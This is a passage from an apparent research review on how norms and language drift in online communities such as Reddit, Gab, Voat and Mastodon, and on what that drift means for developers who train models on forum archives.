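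Van Koevering and colleagues think that communities had less need for their own hate-speech rules once Reddit enforced one directly. This is plausible, but the redesign and the new policy applied to every subreddit at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Other events in the same months or changes in what the Wayback Machine saved could also have contributed. If the explanation is correct, a community without its own rule in 2021 had not necessarily become more tolerant of hate speech.

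### Reasons leaders give for changing rules

Rule pages rarely explain why moderators changed them. Kiene, Hwang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 40 community leaders about this between June and September 2022 for *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities*. Nine came from subreddits, 14 came from Fandom, which hosts fan-written encyclopedias, and 17 ran servers in the Fediverse, a network of independently run social media sites that can exchange posts.

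Many leaders had started from another community's rules. Some Fediverse leaders copied an entire rulebook and never changed it, and many treated the rules of mastodon.social, a large and well-known server, as a benchmark. Leaders copied rules partly to look responsible to other servers, which could block theirs. A rule copied for this reason is some evidence of what other administrators expect, but weak evidence of what the community's own members think.

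Leaders often changed rules when growth created a new problem. During the COVID-19 pandemic, members of one subreddit posted about the same subject every few seconds, so its moderators began moving those posts into a single thread. On a Fediverse server for a city's musicians, the leader restricted self-promotion so that advertisements would not crowd out conversation. These rules may well have reflected members' existing preferences. People who had tolerated an occasional advertisement might object to fifty a day even if their views on advertising had not changed.

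Falling activity could lead moderators to consider loosening the rules. After a television series ended and its subreddit became less active, the moderators discussed whether to allow fan fiction and memes. Other changes depended on who was in charge. The founder of one Fandom wiki returned from a six-month absence, decided that the rules had become too lax, and changed them without consulting the other administrators. Some subreddit moderators held surveys or polls before changing a rule.

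Leaders also put off changes because they had little time, so an outdated rule may remain simply because no volunteer has revised it. Fediverse leaders rarely changed their rules, partly because they could control who joined and block troublesome servers, so unchanged rules there do not necessarily mean that norms are stable.

Kiene and colleagues chose communities with similar rules and interviewed only their leaders, so the interviews cannot show how common each reason is or whether members would give the same account. The interviews do show that when a rule changes can depend on a moderator's workload or a wish to impress other communities, as well as on a change in members' views.

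A 2025 study of 67,545 rules in 5,225 subreddits, covering more than five years, found that members' opinions of how their communities were run improved after moderators added a rule, but the improvement faded after about six months. A favourable reaction in the first few weeks is therefore not good evidence of lasting support. Members may have become used to the rule, or new problems may have arisen.

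### Rules on AI-generated content

The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 gave many communities a reason to write new rules at about the same time. Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2024), in *AI Rules?*, compared the rules of the same 227,737 English-language subreddits in July 2023 and November 2024. The number with a rule on AI rose 108%, from 1,348 to 2,808, while the number with any rules rose 8%.

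Even in November 2024, 1.2% of the subreddits had an AI rule, but most subreddits are small and have no written rules. Among the largest 1%, the share rose from 8.4% to 17.1%. These counts are probably more reliable than the 12-category labels in the longer archive, because the language model only had to detect whether a subreddit had a rule on AI. After its instructions were refined several times, its answers closely matched those of human coders (a score of 0.95).

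Lloyd's team also examined 4,458 AI rules from a wider set of subreddits. About 55% contained an outright ban, and 18% required people to disclose their use of AI. One more specific rule allowed AI-written salsa recipes if the poster made the salsa and added a real photo of it.

Because the comparison uses only two dates, it cannot show when each community acted or whether some adopted a rule and then dropped it. Lloyd and colleagues expected AI rules to keep changing and thought some might disappear if AI use became unremarkable. Many communities may have revised their rules since 2024.

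A new rule banning AI-generated text may be a community's first decision about a new kind of post rather than a case of norm drift, since few forums had much of this text to judge before late 2022. To show that a community had changed its mind, a researcher would need evidence that members had once accepted comparable AI-generated posts. Developers face a similar problem in either case, because an archive that ends in early 2022 contains very few decisions about such posts, and a model trained on it would have little basis for predicting how the community would treat them now.

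The absence of a rule is also hard to interpret. Lloyd and colleagues argue that communities tend to write rules after an incident exposes a disagreement. Social support communities made up 4% of the subreddits with AI rules but 10% of those with rules only on other subjects. Their members may have agreed about AI so widely that they didn't need a written rule.

### Rule text and enforcement

In *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues studied Reddit's norms through 2.8 million comments and described norms as emerging from interaction. The written rule may come later, as it did on r/AskHistorians. A subreddit moderator told Kiene and colleagues that the team had rewritten its rules to match how it already applied them. The leader of a Fandom wiki described a similar overhaul, which brought the community's unwritten rules together in one place.

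Written rules can also change before behaviour does, with little effect on it. Lloyd and colleagues point out that people cannot reliably recognise AI-generated content, which makes a ban hard to enforce. Some members may comply anyway once the rule has made the norm clear, but counting bans does not measure how many do.

Fang and colleagues looked at whether rule changes affected who replied to whom. They matched each subreddit that had changed its rules with one that had not and that shared many of its users. They tested three kinds of rule change against seven measures of interaction, such as the number of active users and how closely they clustered. Only four of the 21 relationships were statistically significant, and about one would be expected by chance. Adding restrictions on content, for example, was associated with more interaction per user. The study did not measure whether members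 obeyed the new rules, so conduct may have changed in other ways.

The gap between when a rule is written and when moderators start enforcing it matters to a developer who uses the written date to decide which training data to keep. Suppose moderators begin removing link-only answers in March but do not write the rule until November. A developer who discards everything from before November loses eight months of decisions that follow the new norm. If the moderators instead write the rule in March but do not enforce it until November, a developer who keeps everything from March on trains the model on eight months of answers that broke the rule but stayed up.

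## Changes in language and conduct within communities

Like saved rule pages, posts are dated, but they come from many more people, so researchers use them to look for changes in how members write and behave.

### Snapshot language models

A snapshot language model is a simple statistical model of how a community wrote in one month. Researchers train a separate model on each month's posts. It is usually a bigram model, which estimates the probability of each word from the word before it by counting pairs of words. Cross-entropy then measures how far a post lies from that month's usage:

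H(d, t) = −(1/|d|) Σ log₂ P_t(w_i | w_{i−1})

*d* is the post and |d| is the number of words in it. P_t(w_i | w_{i−1}) is the probability the model for month *t* assigns to a word given the previous word. The sum runs over all the words in the post, and the result is in bits. Less probable posts have higher cross-entropy.

A two-word beer review, "aroma citrus", can serve as an example, with invented probabilities. In an early month, a quarter of reviews begin with "aroma", and "citrus" follows one in 16 uses of "aroma". The words contribute 2 and 4 bits, so the cross-entropy, which is their average, is 3 bits. A few years later, most members write "S", for smell, and only one review in 64 begins with "aroma". If "citrus" is still as likely to follow "aroma", the words contribute 6 and 4 bits, and the cross-entropy is 5 bits. The same review is now further from the community's usage because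 other members write differently.

Researchers usually use smoothing, which sets aside a little probability for word pairs that never occurred in a month, because a probability of zero would make the cross-entropy infinite. They also have to stop long posts and prolific members from dominating the model. In *Community Identity and User Engagement in a Multi-Community Landscape*, Zhang, Hamilton and colleagues (2017) built each model from 10,000 words, taking five ten-word passages from each of 200 active members. They built 100 such models for each subreddit and month, drawing a new random set of members each time.

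The study covered 283 subreddits in 2013 and 2014. In 60% of them, active members' language was closer to the community's than that of outsiders who commented there only once. The gap was large in r/Cooking, which has a stable, distinctive vocabulary, and in r/Seahawks, where fans of an American football team discuss the latest games. In r/IAmA, a general question-and-answer forum, outsiders matched the community's language as well as members did. A low cross-entropy is therefore weak evidence that someone belongs in a general-interest community.

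Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the nouns in each month's comments differed from those in the subreddit's whole history. The subreddit for *The Walking Dead*, a television series that was still running, was among the fastest-changing, while r/startrek changed less than the median. New episodes give fans new things to talk about, and the resulting change in vocabulary is language drift. Snapshot models used without data on votes or removals also measure only language drift.

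### The member life cycle

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2013) used snapshot models to follow members of two beer-review sites from their first post to their last. Both sites were more than ten years old and had several thousand contributors, according to *The speaker shapes the language and the language shapes the speaker*, a blog post about the study. New members' language at first differed somewhat from the community's, but they gradually learned its usage. They were quick to take up new expressions and coin their own until they stopped adapting, typically about a third of the way through their membership, whether they stayed for one year or ten.

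The community's language continued to change after that. In the example above, a member who keeps using "aroma" goes from 3 bits to 5 even though their own wording stays the same. A recent archive can therefore contain older habits. If many of last year's posts come from members who settled into their style years ago, a model trained only on those posts will still learn some of that style.

The turning point is hard to use in practice because, as Nguyen and colleagues note, it depends on how long the member will eventually stay. The study also measured only language drift. A preference for "S" over "aroma" could itself be a norm, but word counts can't show whether anyone minded the older form.

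People who take part in many communities seem to keep adapting. Tan and Lee (2015), in *All Who Wander*, studied 157,000 Reddit users who had each submitted at least 50 posts. On average, these users tried two or three new subreddits every ten posts. Tan and Lee compared the language of each user's first 50 posts with that of all posts in the same subreddit in the same month. Users kept moving closer to the community in their use of Reddit's 1,000 most frequent words, which include many content words. In their use of grammatical categories and the 100 most frequent words, the distance levelled off. Unlike the beer reviewers, these users did not fall steadily further behind.

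The two results are compatible. The beer study followed members through their whole time on one site, whereas Tan and Lee followed people from one subreddit to another. Someone could learn the vocabulary of a new forum while keeping old habits on another. *ValueScope* offers some support for this, finding that the same users wrote more formally and politely, and joked less, in r/stocks than in r/wallstreetbets, a forum known for profane jargon and risky trades.

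Tan and Lee's method could also account for part of the adaptation they found. Their users moved to smaller subreddits over time, and they tested each post against a monthly model built from text that included that post. A post makes up more of that text in a smaller subreddit, which slightly lowers its cross-entropy. The effect should be minor for frequent words.

The study's main measure covers only language. Its vote data show that users' posts increasingly beat the median score in their subreddit. But users were changing both what they posted and where, so the rising scores are not evidence that any community had changed its norms.

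### Recent rates of semantic change

Established words can also take on new meanings. In *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*, Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured this on PTT, a Taiwanese bulletin board with 19 years of posts; on eight subreddits; and on MoltBook, a forum whose participants are all AI agents.

They gave each word an embedding based on the words around it. For each forum, they first trained a model on all the text and then adjusted a copy to the text from each week or month. Drift is the average distance between a word's embeddings in one period and the next, with 0 meaning no change in direction. Neighbourhood stability compares the word's 25 nearest neighbours in the two periods, and is 1 if all 25 are the same.

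| Forum | Periods compared | Drift | Neighbourhood stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTT | Successive months | 0.111 | 0.332 |
| Reddit | Successive weeks | 0.120 | 0.384 |
| MoltBook | Successive weeks | 0.226 | 0.268 |

The stability figures mean that a typical word kept about 14 of its 25 neighbours from one week to the next on Reddit and about 11 on MoltBook. Multiplying the weekly drift by 52 would not give an annual rate, because a word can move away and come back, and some of the movement is noise from having only a week's text. Longer periods average out more of this noise, so the similar figures for PTT and Reddit do not mean that Reddit's language changes four times as fast as PTT's.

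MoltBook's drift was nearly twice Reddit's, which may be partly because MoltBook was new; the eight weeks in the study were its entire history. Lin and colleagues also measured a drift of 0.461 in the first weeks of r/vibecoding, a subreddit for people who program with AI. They attribute this to rapid growth, from 25 documents in the first week to 644 in the sixth, and do not treat the figure as comparable. Drift on Chirper, an earlier forum for AI agents, was 0.135, not far above Reddit's.

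The researchers put more weight on whether a word's large movements tend to follow one another. The correlation between successive periods was 0.313 on Reddit and 0.167 on MoltBook, where it was no higher than expected with the weeks in random order. Their explanation is that the forum's conversations do not update the agents' underlying models, so the agents cannot build up shared conventions as people do. This is plausible, but MoltBook's eight weeks are a very short series. When the researchers cut longer series from PTT and Reddit to the same number of comparisons, the correlations fell to 0.039 and 0.021, below MoltBook's.

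All of these figures describe language drift. On MoltBook, for example, the agents used "crustafarian" for followers of a religion they had invented. The word moved away from neighbours such as "tenets" and towards "scripture" and "taoism", but this does not show whether the agents' view of the religion had changed.

### Hateful language on Gab

Gab, a social network launched in August 2016, placed few limits on hateful speech. *Hate begets Hate* (Mathew, Illendula and colleagues, 2019) studied its posts from October 2016 to June 2018. For each month, users who had included terms from a list of 187 hateful words and phrases in at least two posts started with a hate score of 1, and everyone else started with 0. Each user's score then moved, over five rounds, towards the scores of the people they followed or reposted.

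For each month, the researchers trained one snapshot model on posts by high-scoring users and another on posts by low-scoring users. They then measured the cross-entropy of all the month's posts under each model. From about May 2017, Gab's posts as a whole were closer to the language of the hateful users. (Like Zhang and colleagues, they print the formula without the logarithm and minus sign, but they treat higher values as more distant, which requires both.)

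This result could occur even if other members never changed how they wrote. The test posts included those by the hateful users, and users with consistently high scores posted more than four times as often as those with consistently low ones. If the hateful users became more numerous or more active, the overall language of the test posts would move towards theirs. A test on posts by a fixed set of other members would be more informative. The scores are also imperfect. When annotators checked 400 accounts with consistently high or low scores, the method's accuracy was 73% for hateful accounts and 67% for the others.

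Other evidence suggests that conduct on Gab did change. The share of posts with at least one term from the list rose, and newer users reached a high hate score sooner than earlier users had. The evidence for norm drift is weaker, because Gab permitted hateful posts from the start. Hateful posts received their first reply after an average of 7.2 hours, versus 10.4 for other posts, but 92% of those first replies came from hateful users. These averages also cover the whole period, and Mathew and colleagues would have needed to compare reactions to similar posts in 2016 and 2018 to show that Gab's members had become more tolerant.

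### Strength of approval and agreement

*ValueScope* comes closer to measuring norm drift, because it estimates how a community would receive different versions of the same remark. It uses Jackson's 1966 return potential model, a curve that relates the amount of a behaviour to the approval it earns. If a forum liked slightly sarcastic replies but disliked very sarcastic ones, the curve would rise to a peak at the amount of sarcasm the community likes best, then fall.

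The researchers drew such curves for 13 subreddits, using comments posted between 2019 and 2023. A language model rewrote each comment in five versions, for example from very toxic to very supportive, while trying to keep the content the same. A second model rated each version on the scale, and a third, trained on the subreddit's votes, predicted its score. In their example, changing "ty!" to "thank you" raises the formality from 0.2 to 0.4 and the predicted score from 2 to 5, a difference the method attributes to the added formality.

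Two further measures of the norm are its intensity, which is how strongly the community approves or disapproves of a behaviour, and its crystallization, which is how far members agree. Suppose very sarcastic comments average five points on each of two forums, but their scores range from 4 to 6 on one and from −10 to 20 on the other. The norm is equally intense on both forums but more crystallized on the first. Crystallization can miss disagreement over a single comment, because the score is upvotes minus downvotes. A comment with 200 upvotes and 195 downvotes scores the same as one with five upvotes and no downvotes.

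Jackson expected norms to be unstable where people hold strong views but disagree. To test this, the researchers split the data at 2021 and used linear regression to predict the later change in intensity. The first regression used only the earlier intensity, and the second added crystallization. The table shows the coefficients from the second regression. R² is the share of the variation in the change that each regression explains.

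| Norm | Coefficient for intensity | Coefficient for crystallization | R², intensity only | R², both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 0.16 | −0.14 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Supportiveness | 0.05 | −0.13 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Sarcasm | 0.45 | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Humour | 0.50 | −0.13 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Formality | 0.27 | −0.07 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 2.57 | −0.35 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

For all six norms, the change was larger where views had been stronger and where agreement had been weaker, as Jackson expected. But adding agreement to the regression raised R² by only 0.06 for politeness and supportiveness, and by at most 0.01 for the other four. Even with both measures, the regression left at least 72% of the variation unexplained, so moderators who used it to predict which norms would change would often be wrong.

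The outcome also measures only how strongly a community approves or disapproves of something, so it can miss a change from one to the other. If a community came to like supportive comments even more, this would count as a shift. If it went from liking sarcasm to disliking it just as strongly, this would not count, although a model trained on the earlier votes would now be badly out of date.

The researchers also tracked intensity in six-month periods. In r/republican and r/democrats, the preference for humour and supportiveness rose steeply around the 2020 US presidential election and then declined until 2023. In r/libertarian, the preference for supportiveness grew over the years, with less sign of an election effect. In 2021, members who disliked the culture of r/wallstreetbets created r/wallstreetbetsnew. The new forum came to favour supportive comments more and humour less, while the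 original moved the other way.

These are signs of norm drift, but the method does not fully separate norm drift from language drift. The versions of a comment have the same content, but the original comments from late 2020 were probably about different subjects from those of 2022. People may welcome jokes about an election more than jokes about tax policy without any change in their general taste for humour. A stricter test would score one fixed set of comments with models trained on votes from different years.

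Even that test would depend on predicted votes and artificial comments. The preference models ordered pairs of real comments correctly 74% of the time on average. People who knew the subreddits considered 71% of the rewritten comments suitable for posting, compared with 91% of the originals.

### Averages over changing groups

Most of these studies average over whoever was active at the time, which can produce a false trend or hide a real one. Suppose that long-standing members of a forum upvote 20% of the link-only answers they see, and newer members upvote 60%. If long-standing members cast 80% of the votes, the overall rate is 28%. Once newer members cast half of the votes, it rises to 40%, even though neither group's rate has changed.

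Now suppose both groups become stricter over the same period, and their rates fall to 12% and 44%. The overall rate is still 28%, so the average shows no change. If the rates fall only to 15% and 50%, the overall rate rises to 32.5%, and the forum appears to have become more tolerant even though both groups have become less so.

Researchers can guard against this by dividing members into cohorts by when they joined and following each separately. But members also leave, and if those who dislike link-only answers leave first, approval within a cohort will rise without anyone having changed their mind. The safest method is to follow the same people throughout. Tan and Lee could do this for the first 50 posts because everyone in their sample had written at least that many.

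In *Effects of Mainstream Visibility on Conspiracy Communities*, Attanasio, Corso and colleagues (2025) found lasting differences in language between groups who joined r/conspiracy at different points in a surge of attention in 2019. They could not tell whether the group whose language was closest to that of established members had adapted to them or had written like them from the start. Because the study measured language, it doesn't show whether the groups had different norms.

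On Gab, the number of users with medium or high hate scores jumped in December 2017, when Twitter removed several prominent accounts. Only 262 of the 11,326 high-scoring users that month had just joined, so new arrivals from Twitter are unlikely to be the main explanation. Most of the others were already on Gab, and their scores may have risen because they posted more hateful material, or because the people they followed or reposted did.

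Whether a developer should correct for changes in membership depends on what the model is for. In the first example above, the forum as a whole now approves of more link-only answers, so a model meant to reflect the current forum should learn the 40% rate. This is norm drift even though no individual has changed. But if many of the newer members soon leave, the rate will fall again, and a model trained before they left will be out of date.

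## What surges of newcomers do to norms

Membership usually changes gradually, but sometimes thousands of people join a community within weeks. If they bring different habits, the archive from that period may contain many posts that established members would not have accepted. A developer who trains a model on those posts needs to know whether they reflect a new norm or are violations that nobody has dealt with yet.

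### Eternal September

Members of online communities often call such a surge an "Eternal September". The name comes from Usenet, a network of discussion groups that predates the web. Each September, new university students got internet accounts and began posting without knowing Usenet's customs. According to the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang quoted in the blog post *The September that never ended*, Usenet could absorb each fairly small wave of newcomers within a few months.

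The same entry dates the end of this pattern to September 1993, wrongly stating that America Online (AOL), a commercial online service, gave its users access to Usenet that month. AOL opened its connection to Usenet on February 28, 1994, as Driscoll (2023) points out in *Do we misremember Eternal September?*. In January 1994, the artist Dave Fischer had already joked in a newsgroup that "September 1993 will go down in net.history as the September that never ended." Nobody in that discussion mentioned AOL, although some people recalled earlier panics over users of other networks. Delphi, a service with about 100,000 subscribers, had connected to the internet in early 1993. Fischer therefore picked September 1993, looking back, to mark a general widening of access, and AOL's million users came the following year.

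Grossman (1997), in *net.wars*, describes how an influx of AOL users affected one newsgroup, alt.best.of.internet. Members reposted the best messages from elsewhere and allowed no comments or original messages. This worked while newcomers were few. Then AOL put the group at the top of its list of suggestions, and many AOL users went there to post a first "hello". Established members angrily told them to read the group's guidelines, usually without explaining how to find them. Others joined in, and the complaints took up more space than the greetings had.

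The number of newcomers was only part of the problem. AOL charged $3.50 an hour and had no way to read Usenet offline, so its users had a reason to hurry their posts. Its software also made it easy to confuse a private reply with a public one, and hard to find a group's guidelines. CompuServe, which was nearly twice AOL's size, saw these problems, designed its own connection to avoid them, and never got as bad a reputation. The comparison suggests that a large group of newcomers need not cause a large number of violations, although Grossman describes reputations and doesn't count violations.

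Usenet's earlier culture may not have been as good as its members remembered. Driscoll notes that by 1993 Usenet was already known for being unfriendly to outsiders. Boing Boing (2015) reported that Fischer later attributed his fond memories mostly to "heavy rose-tinting and confirmation bias".

### How a surge could change a norm

The usual explanation is that newcomers arrive faster than established members can teach them, so more posts break the norm, and later newcomers copy those posts because they take them to be normal.

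Newcomers learn a forum's norms from existing members, who can teach only a limited number at a time. Suppose a forum has 1,000 members who know its norms, and together they can teach 100 newcomers a month. If 600 students arrive at once and nobody else joins, the members need six months to teach them all. If 150 people arrive every month, the number who have not yet learned the norms grows by 50 a month and reaches 600 after a year.

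Now suppose that newcomers who have learned the norms help teach others, so that each month the forum can teach one person for every ten members who know them. With the same 150 arrivals a month, the backlog peaks at about 140 in the fifth month and is gone by the ninth. These numbers are invented and don't account for people who leave, but they show that even a permanent increase in arrivals need not overwhelm a community.

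### Ten subreddits that became defaults

Reddit once subscribed every new user to a set of default subreddits, which it also showed to visitors who were not logged in. Reddit's administrators chose the defaults, so a subreddit could gain a huge audience without doing anything differently. r/NotTheOnion, a forum for strange but true news, had about 240,000 subscribers when it became a default in May 2014 and more than three million a year later.

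Lin, Salehi and colleagues (2017), in *Better When It Was Smaller?*, used this as a natural experiment. They analysed 45.7 million comments from ten subreddits, four of which became defaults in July 2013 and six in May 2014. For three of their measures, they compared the 12 months before the change with a six-month transition and the 12 months after that. The table shows how the two later periods differed from the first, adjusted for the subreddit and for how heavily moderators were deleting comments.

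| Measure | Model's baseline | Transition | Following 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average comment score | 4.88 | −0.35 | +0.30 |
| Share of comments with a complaint | 1.21% | −0.11 points | −0.10 points |
| Difference in topics from the rest of Reddit | 0.259 | −0.003 | +0.005 |

Scores fell during the transition and then rose above their earlier level. Complaints, which the researchers identified from phrases such as "shitpost" and "troll post", became slightly rarer. For the third measure, they compared each subreddit's mix of topics with Reddit's as a whole, using a topic model, which infers topics from words that tend to occur together. Neither change in this measure was statistically significant, so the subreddits did not become noticeably more generic.

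Attention did become more concentrated. The researchers linked any two users who had commented on at least two of the same posts in a month, and used the pattern of links to estimate how much people clustered around a few posts. The exponent describing this pattern, which falls as clustering increases, was about 30% lower for every tenfold increase in active commenters. This relationship is with size rather than default status, but becoming a default made the subreddits much larger.

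### What the before-and-after comparison can show

The main analysis has no comparison group. Lin and colleagues looked informally at several similar subreddits that never became defaults, and show the results for one, r/facepalm. As in the defaults, its scores rose steadily, complaints fell slightly, and topics were fairly stable. The only clear difference was that it had no major dip in scores. The long-term improvement in the ten defaults may therefore have been part of a trend across Reddit, and the dip is the change most likely to have come from the surge.

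The dip could mean that members liked the subreddit less, or that they were downvoting newcomers who broke its norms, which would suggest the norms were still in force.

The recovery is also ambiguous, because a comment's score depends on how many people vote. If 10 people vote and 8 approve, the score is 6. If 20 people vote and 13 approve, the score is still 6, although approval has fallen from 80% to 65%. A larger audience could have hidden such a decline. The researchers did not separate established members from newcomers, so they could not rule out that established members were unhappy and newcomers outvoted them.

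Another limitation is how the subreddits were selected. Administrators chose ones that were already successful and probably had broad appeal, and the researchers then chose ten popular ones of these. A small support group with unusual norms might have reacted very differently.

Subscriber counts also exaggerate how many people took part. In all ten subreddits, the number of people who commented each month jumped at first. Over the following year, it tripled in r/dataisbeautiful but fell by 9% in r/books. Lin and colleagues suggest a simple model in which a fixed number of people join each month and a fixed share of active members leave. If 10,000 people join and a fifth of the active members leave every month, the total levels off at 50,000. People keep joining at the same rate, but most of them soon leave.

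### r/nosleep and the cost of strict enforcement

In r/nosleep, one of the ten subreddits, members post horror stories and commenters must treat them as true. Few newcomers would guess this norm. Even "nice story" breaks it, because it implies the story is made up. The subreddit had just over 240,000 subscribers when it became a default on May 7, 2014. That number doubled in less than a month, and by October 2016 it was 7.8 million.

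For *Surviving an "Eternal September"* (2016), Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill interviewed 12 people involved in the subreddit, including four moderators. Their interviewees thought it had come through the surge without serious damage, and gave three main reasons:

- About a dozen moderators enforced the rules strictly and consistently. They used a private subreddit to agree on announcements and decisions.
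- Ordinary members "buried" comments that broke the norm by downvoting them until Reddit hid them, so moderators did not have to deal with every violation immediately.
- Software limited the damage. AutoModerator caught simple violations, a message in the comment box reminded people of the rules, and nobody could post more than one story every 24 hours.

The interviewees also described costs. The surge may not have weakened the norm that stories must be believable, but moderators responded by tightening the rule to explicitly exclude supernatural stories, such as those about demons or vampires. Some established members thought they could write such stories believably and resented the change. One writer contributed less as a result.

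Kiene and colleagues present their three reasons as proposals for others to test. They managed to recruit only one former member, so people the surge drove away may be missing from their account. The surge was also a milder test than the subscriber numbers suggest, because according to Lin and colleagues, the number of people commenting in r/nosleep grew by only 8% in the year after the initial jump.

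### Learning before the first comment

Rajadesingan, Resnick and Budak (2020), in *Quick, Community-Specific Learning*, found that newcomers do much of their learning about norms without first breaking them. This matters during a large surge, which would bring many violations if newcomers had to break a norm to learn it. The study covered 65 political subreddits between April 2017 and February 2018. An automatic classifier labelled comments as toxic if they were rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people likely to leave a discussion.

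r/NeutralPolitics was one of the least toxic. Only 4.2% of its comments were toxic, compared with 22.2% across political subreddits. The people who joined had already been slightly less toxic elsewhere than those who did not join, by 2.9 percentage points. In their first comment in r/NeutralPolitics, the rate was another 13.2 points below their own rate in other political subreddits. In r/uncensorednews, where toxic comments were unusually common, newcomers adjusted in the opposite direction and became 10.4 points more toxic.

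Across the 65 subreddits, for each percentage point by which a community differed from the average, newcomers adjusted their first comments by 0.59 points. Their choice of community accounted for another 0.28 points. Further learning in the first month added practically nothing, and newcomers whose first comments fitted in were only slightly more likely to stay. Newcomers also kept behaving as before in other subreddits, so they had adapted to the particular community rather than changed their general habits.

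This makes the first step of the Eternal September explanation less convincing, at least for toxicity, because newcomers seem to learn mostly by observing the community. But it supports the second step. If people copy what they see, newcomers to a community with many visible violations will learn the wrong norm.

Rajadesingan and colleagues chose subreddits with stable levels of toxicity, which excludes any that newcomers had overwhelmed. They also suggest that toxicity is easier to pick up by observation than a norm like the one in r/nosleep. They could not recover 57% of removed comments. Most of these had disappeared within 30 seconds, probably because of AutoModerator, and some may have been newcomers' real first comments. The missing comments could make newcomers to polite subreddits look better behaved than they were, but they cannot explain why newcomers to hostile ones became more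 toxic.

### Posting the rules

Communities can also make a norm easier to see. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) reports an experiment in r/science, which had 13.5 million subscribers and about 1,200 volunteer moderators. In the month before the experiment, moderators had removed roughly 52% of newcomers' comments. The experiment covered 2,190 discussions over 29 days, and the moderators did not know which were part of the treatment. Only some discussions had a notice at the top, which explained that moderators would remove jokes, memes, abuse, medical advice and off-topic comments, according to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*.

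Without the notice, a newcomer's comment had a 52.5% chance of complying with the rules. The notice raised this by about eight percentage points and increased the number of newcomers' comments by 70% on average. It is not clear whether the notice changed how people behaved or attracted people who were more likely to comply anyway.

The two effects change the number of removals in opposite directions. If discussions without the notice had 100 newcomer comments, moderators would remove about 48. With the notice, newcomers would post about 170 comments in the same discussions, but a larger share would follow the rules, and moderators would remove about 66. This is a rough calculation from averages, but it shows how an archive could contain more violations even as newcomers got better at following the rules.

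### Migrations between platforms

In the cases so far, established members still had the support of moderators or software. Voat, a site modelled on Reddit, had very little moderation and received several waves of users when Reddit banned communities for harassment, conspiracy theories and other violations. In *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities*, Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues (2025) studied what happened to six of the site's general-interest forums, on subjects such as gaming and funny pictures.

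Average toxicity in these forums, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from about 0.12 in late 2015 to more than 0.24 by mid-2018, then levelled off. It barely changed on r/funny, the Reddit equivalent of the largest forum. Tomašević and colleagues divided users by whether they had arrived before or after the most recent ban. Until 2018, newcomers and existing users increasingly interacted within their own groups. Few newcomers became as well connected as the top tenth of existing users, so the forums grew more toxic without newcomers taking over the most central positions. After September 2018, the two groups mixed more. The researchers conclude that the later arrivals were joining communities where hostility was already normal.

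The number of active users peaked in July 2015, just after the first major ban, but most of the increase in toxicity came after that peak, so it is hard to explain by newcomers outnumbering the old members. Slow replacement seems more likely, because existing users gradually left and each wave of newcomers counted as "existing" by the next ban. The toxicity figure is an average over everyone active that month, so it could have doubled without any original member becoming more hostile.

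The outcome varied between forums too. Over the whole period, toxicity was 81% higher in Voat's forum for funny posts than in its Reddit counterpart, but only 2% higher in the technology forum. Tomašević and colleagues say their results are descriptive rather than causal. Voat's lack of moderation and the kind of people it attracted might have made it more toxic even without the bans.

Migrants to Mastodon, a network of independently run social media servers, seem to have adapted in the other direction. *Flocking to Mastodon* (2023) reports that people who moved there after Elon Musk bought Twitter wrote toxic posts about half as often on Mastodon (2.8%) as on Twitter (5.5%). This fits the finding that people adjust to each community, but topic could explain part of the difference. An earlier analysis cited in *Straddling Two Platforms* (2025) found that migrants' Mastodon posts focused more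 on the migration and on Mastodon's wider network, while their tweets covered a broad range of subjects. Many migrants also kept using Twitter, so a surge can recede before a community has settled on a response.

Newcomers and established members can also influence each other. In January 2025, when the United States seemed about to ban TikTok, more than three million English-speaking users moved to the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, according to research cited in *Machine Translation in the Wild* (2026). *Discipline and Resistance* (2025) describes how existing users defended the platform's norms with jokes and playful corrections. But *From Platform Migration to Cultural Integration* (2025) reports that existing users also adopted a hashtag the newcomers had brought, #wlw (women who love women), and gave it their own meanings. The hashtag's spread is an example of language drift, although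 some users said it made them feel more included.

A surge may not reach every member. Xiaohongshu's algorithm selects the posts each person sees, so two users can have very different impressions of who is on the platform. Zhou and Zhou (2026), in *Making Sense of Audience Change*, examined 262 comments about a supposed influx of men after the platform launched a World Cup channel in June 2026. Some users described the recommendations as a boundary between groups that sometimes failed. The study covers perceptions and did not measure whether the audience or its norms had changed. It suggests that a post on such a platform may collect likes only because the algorithm never showed it to people who would have objected.

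### Surges in an archive

Violations can build up in an archive even if the community's judgement stays the same. Suppose a forum normally gets 1,000 comments a month, of which 50 break its norms, and moderators remove 40 of those. About 1% of the remaining comments are then violations. During a surge of newcomers, the forum gets 4,000 comments in a month, of which 800 break the norms, and the moderators have time to remove only 200. Violations now make up about 16% of the remaining comments. If the moderators later remove another 400, the share falls to about 6%.

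A developer who copied the archive during the surge would therefore have a different record of that month than one who copied it a year later. Density-guided training could be especially vulnerable because it gives every accepted reply equal weight. If newcomers mostly asked similar questions, their replies could dominate that part of the archive even if they were a minority overall.

Developers can use votes to filter out some of these violations. On r/nosleep, a heavily downvoted comment stayed in the archive unless a moderator removed it, but its low score showed that members disapproved. A developer who kept every surviving comment regardless of score would lose that information. Votes are little help with other norms. Rajadesingan and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.028) between a comment's score and its toxicity, so a developer who wanted a model to learn a norm against toxic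 comments would need records of which comments moderators removed.

A norm is more likely to have changed if similar posts still survive and earn approval after moderators have caught up and most short-term visitors have left. Scores in the ten default subreddits were lower for six months, which suggests waiting at least that long before judging. The Voat case suggests that a real change may take years, and that comparing the months just before and after a surge might easily miss it.

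Older posts in the archive can also become outdated because of how established members respond to newcomers. The r/nosleep stories from before May 2014 contain none of the newcomers' mistakes, but a model trained only on them might still write a vampire story, which the moderators' later rule would exclude.

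## Repeated surveys of people and repeated tests of models

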